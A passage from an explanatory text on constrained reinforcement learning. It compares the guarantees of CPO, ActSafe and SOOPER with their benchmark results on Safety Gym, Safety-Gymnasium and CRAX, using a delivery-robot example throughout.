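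$$V_c^{\pi_{k+1}}\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\nu}\,\gamma\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\nu=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the permitted excess is about $54\alpha$. Total discounted cost can't exceed 20, so with a budget of 5 the bound is informative only if the permitted excess is below 15, which requires $\alpha$ below 0.28. Cutting the permitted excess from 15 to 1 would require a trust region 225 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that guarantees cost stays within the budget, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small.

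The excess doesn't build up from one update to the next, because each update starts from the current policy's cost, but it doesn't shrink either. With a fixed trust region, the bound on total violation grows linearly with the number of updates, whereas the tabular bounds grow like $\sqrt K$ or more slowly.

The bound also assumes an exact solution, which CPO's implementation only approximates:

- It treats reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights, and the KL divergence as a quadratic one.
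- It estimates the gradients and the current cost from sampled episodes.
- It solves the resulting linear systems approximately, by the conjugate gradient method.
- It shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints.
- If no step within the trust region appears feasible, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

To allow for these errors, the experiments add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, which serves as a safety margin. In simulated running and gathering tasks, CPO kept this enlarged cost close to its limit. The primal-dual baseline usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. In one task, the baseline's cost rose sharply when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the multiplier had fallen by then.

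### What a neural network does not supply

Suppose the delivery robot sees the building through a colour camera with 64 by 64 pixels. Each image consists of 12,288 numbers, and no image ever repeats because the light and the passers-by change. If every possible image counts as a state, the logarithm $Z$ in the tabular confidence radius is about 136,000. After one visit, the radius is about 370, even though the bump probability it bounds lies between 0 and 1. Narrowing the radius to 0.1 would take 13.6 million visits to the same image, so a tabular zero-violation learner would follow its baseline forever.

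A network can still predict a bump probability for a new image because it has learned from similar ones. The prediction may be good, but its error has no proven limit. A common substitute for such a limit is an ensemble of networks with different random starting weights, where disagreement between their predictions is used to measure uncertainty. But if none of the networks was trained on images of wheelchairs, they may all predict a low bump probability when a wheelchair is in the lobby.

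| Ingredient of the proofs | What it does in the tabular theorems | What deep methods use |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Show where the data are thin | Similarity learned by a network |
| Valid confidence intervals | Make pessimistic costs an upper limit on true costs | Sampled averages, or disagreement within an ensemble |
| A solved planning problem | Ensures that the plan looks at least as good as $\pi^*$ | A limited number of gradient steps |
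| A known margin | Caps the multiplier or determines when to leave the baseline | A tuned step size or penalty |

The missing intervals matter most for safety, because without them the test that should reject unsafe policies is itself only an estimate.

The Slater margin can be easier to find when hazards don't move, because a robot that stands still in a safe place incurs no cost, so the margin equals the whole budget. This doesn't provide a safe starting policy for a walking robot, though, because a network with random weights can't keep the robot standing still.

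### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the learner has to generalise. The benchmark has 18 constrained tasks, and each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The experiments used a cost limit of 25 per episode and three random seeds for each method on each task. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged robot for 100 million.

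The table shows results averaged over all 18 tasks, scaled so that each result for unconstrained PPO equals 1. TRPO is an older trust-region method, and TRPO-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier to it.

| Method | Final reward | Final policy's excess over budget | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
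| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The final policies of the two Lagrangian methods were close to the budget. CPO's final policies still exceeded it by 59 percent as much as those of a method that ignores costs. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximation errors and infer that their tasks are harder than those of 2017. But they also left out the learned safety margin, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the approximation errors from that of the missing margin.

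The averages don't show how results differed between robots. On the four-legged robot's tasks, PPO-Lagrangian barely exceeded the budget but earned a normalised reward of 0.0. CPO earned 0.55 and exceeded the budget by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did. A final policy may therefore be safe without having learned anything useful.

The last column counts every unsafe step during training, including those within the budget. Ray and colleagues prefer this measure because it reflects the harm that occurred. As with signed violation, cautious episodes can offset unsafe ones, and they acknowledge that a wildly oscillating run can score the same as a steady one.

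### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In two of them, CarButton and PointGoal, no algorithm found a policy within the budget in the allotted steps. CPO was typically cautious early in training and improved its reward slowly.

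Oscillation also remains a practical problem. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several methods on another benchmark, Bullet Safety Gymnasium, with a limit of 25. Most struggled to find a consistently safe policy, which the paper attributes to oscillations near the constraint boundary. Its own method had negligible violations in all but one task, with slightly lower reward.

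The largest of these comparisons is in *CRAX*, by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026). They trained eight methods on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with a cost budget of 25. They used ten seeds and trained each run for 500 million steps. The table shows in how many tasks the final policy's average cost was below the budget. The last column shows in how many of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty a method earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed below the budget.

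| Method | How it handles cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region with a cost limit | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | Damped multiplier | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates reward and cost steps | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 |
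| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 |

Tomilin and colleagues estimated the positive violation of four methods on the Level 1 tasks from evaluation episodes and averaged it over training. P3O most often had the best safe reward at the end of training, but it had the highest average violation in seven of the eight tasks. Although its final policy was safe in a task that limits a humanoid's speed, its average excess during training was larger than the whole budget. If episodes last 1,000 steps, that excess adds up to over 12.5 million units of cost in one run.

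PPO-PID had less constraint violation during training than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either method exceeded the budget. PPO-PID sets the multiplier with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess and the rate of change. PPO-Lagrangian uses only the accumulated excess.

In the delivery robot's circling example from the section on Lagrangian methods, adding half of the current excess to the multiplier means the robot goes at most about 1 bump over budget, instead of 1.6, and its swings die out within a few thousand shifts. Its total positive violation stops growing at about 1,200 bumps, whereas the plain method adds 2,000 on every circuit. The robot also settles at exactly 5 bumps, because this form of damping doesn't shift the solution as regularisation does. The calculation assumes exact values, which a deep method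 doesn't have.

Camera images made the tasks much harder. With 64 by 64 colour images, no method learned a meaningful policy in five of the eight Level 1 tasks. In the other three, the constrained methods gave up reward without reliably staying within the budget.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much results vary between runs. With three seeds, as in the 2019 study, the 95 percent confidence interval extended about 40 percent either side of the mean, compared with 22 percent for five seeds. In one task, changing a single PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Rankings by reward are therefore fragile, although the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed near the budget under most settings.

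### ActSafe and learned models of the environment

Model-based methods are closer to the tabular algorithms because they learn to predict the next state and can plan pessimistically with those predictions. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves that its algorithm meets the budget in every episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The algorithm starts from a set of safe policies. It first explores where its model is most uncertain, choosing only policies that are safe under every plausible model, and later maximises reward.

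The proof makes the kind of assumptions described earlier for continuous motion, namely that the dynamics and costs are smooth and that the dynamics have bounded complexity under a known kernel. It also assumes Gaussian disturbances and at least one safe policy to start from.

Under these assumptions, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty) has valid confidence intervals. Safety Gym breaks the smoothness assumption because its cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard.

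The theorem also bounds the number of exploratory episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy. The bound contains $H^6/\varepsilon^2$, and $H^6$ is 64 million for episodes of 20 steps. The experiments with Gaussian processes ran for ten episodes on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring, but a version without pessimism did, which suggests that pessimism kept the exploration safe. Even this implementation checks only a sample of plausible trajectories, not every plausible model.

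For camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks and adds a penalty for their disagreement to the predicted cost. The theory specifies how large this penalty must be, but in the experiments it was a tuned setting. During a warm-up of 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, the agent collected data without any safety requirement. After that, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods on Safety Gym tasks, but not zero. The guarantee does not cover the warm-up or the neural network version of the method.

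In the proof, "calibrated" means that the intervals contain the truth for every state and action at once, in every episode. In practice, engineers can recalibrate a network so that its 99 percent intervals contain 99 percent of held-out observations. That still leaves about ten misses in an episode of 1,000 steps, and the misses may be concentrated in the unfamiliar situations where safety depends on the intervals.

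Other learned models have similar limitations. *CAPSULE* (2026) uses an ensemble to correct unsafe actions and substantially reduces violations over a million steps and five seeds. Its figures come from separate evaluation episodes, so they exclude violations that occur while collecting training data. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for each task, but its agents still break the safety limits during training, mostly early on.

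### Falling back on a cautious policy

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts from a conservative policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. If the sum reaches the budget, SOOPER switches to the conservative policy.

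Suppose the delivery robot could leave the lobby during a shift, and its conservative policy is to work in the corridor. After six steps it has had 2 bumps. Another step in the lobby adds 0.35 expected bumps, the remaining 13 steps in the corridor add 1.95, and the allowance for uncertainty adds 0.5. The total is 4.8, so the robot may stay. If it then bumps into someone, the total for another lobby step rises to 5.65, so the robot moves to the corridor.

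The paper proves that, with high probability over the run, every episode meets the budget in expectation, and that regret grows sublinearly. The proof requires smoothness, calibration, and a conservative policy whose expected future cost is at most that of the optimal policy in every state. The last condition is much stronger than the tabular requirement, which is that the policy have a known safe cost from the start of an episode. A policy that is cautious in the states it usually visits may not satisfy the stronger condition in states it has never visited.

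SOOPER's implementation replaces the calibrated model with a neural ensemble and also learns the reward and cost functions, which the theory treats as known. The researchers ran each experiment with five seeds and recorded the largest average cost at any point in training, so earlier violations counted even if the final policy was safe. SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the conservative policy. It also stayed within the budget when learning from camera images, though with a pretrained image encoder.

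The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit and ended with roughly twice the conservative policy's reward. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, although five runs are again too few to reveal rare failures.

### How much of the theory carries over

The SOOPER paper presents its hardware results as evidence that its theory translates to the real world. Other experiments support several design ideas from theory. Damping the multiplier reduced violations during training in CRAX, and removing pessimism made ActSafe unsafe. In 2017, a safety margin on the cost brought CPO's true cost closer to its limit. An adaptive penalty also worked better than a fixed one in CRAX, where PPO-Lagrangian ended safely in 23 of 24 tasks, compared with 12 for the fixed penalty.

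These ideas don't improve every measure equally. PPO-PID violated the constraints less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on the easiest tasks, but its final policies were safe in only 19 of the 24 tasks overall. An engineer who compared only the final policies would choose PPO-Lagrangian, even though it had more violation during training on the easiest tasks.

The case against transferring the guarantees is stronger. CPO's theorem covers every update, yet CPO exceeded the budget on almost all Safety Gym tasks. ActSafe's theorem covers every episode, but its neural version still had violations. Neither result contradicts the theorems, because the implementations didn't satisfy their assumptions. SOOPER had no recorded violations, which is consistent with its theorem, but nobody has shown that its ensemble is calibrated as the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't establish a failure probability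 for the race car.

According to the textbook, physical systems often still need separate safeguards during training and deployment. One option is a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action before the robot carries it out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a suitable filter need not reduce final performance compared with training directly under hard safety constraints. In its Safety-Gymnasium experiments, approximate filters can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training, provided they leave the robot enough freedom to learn the task.
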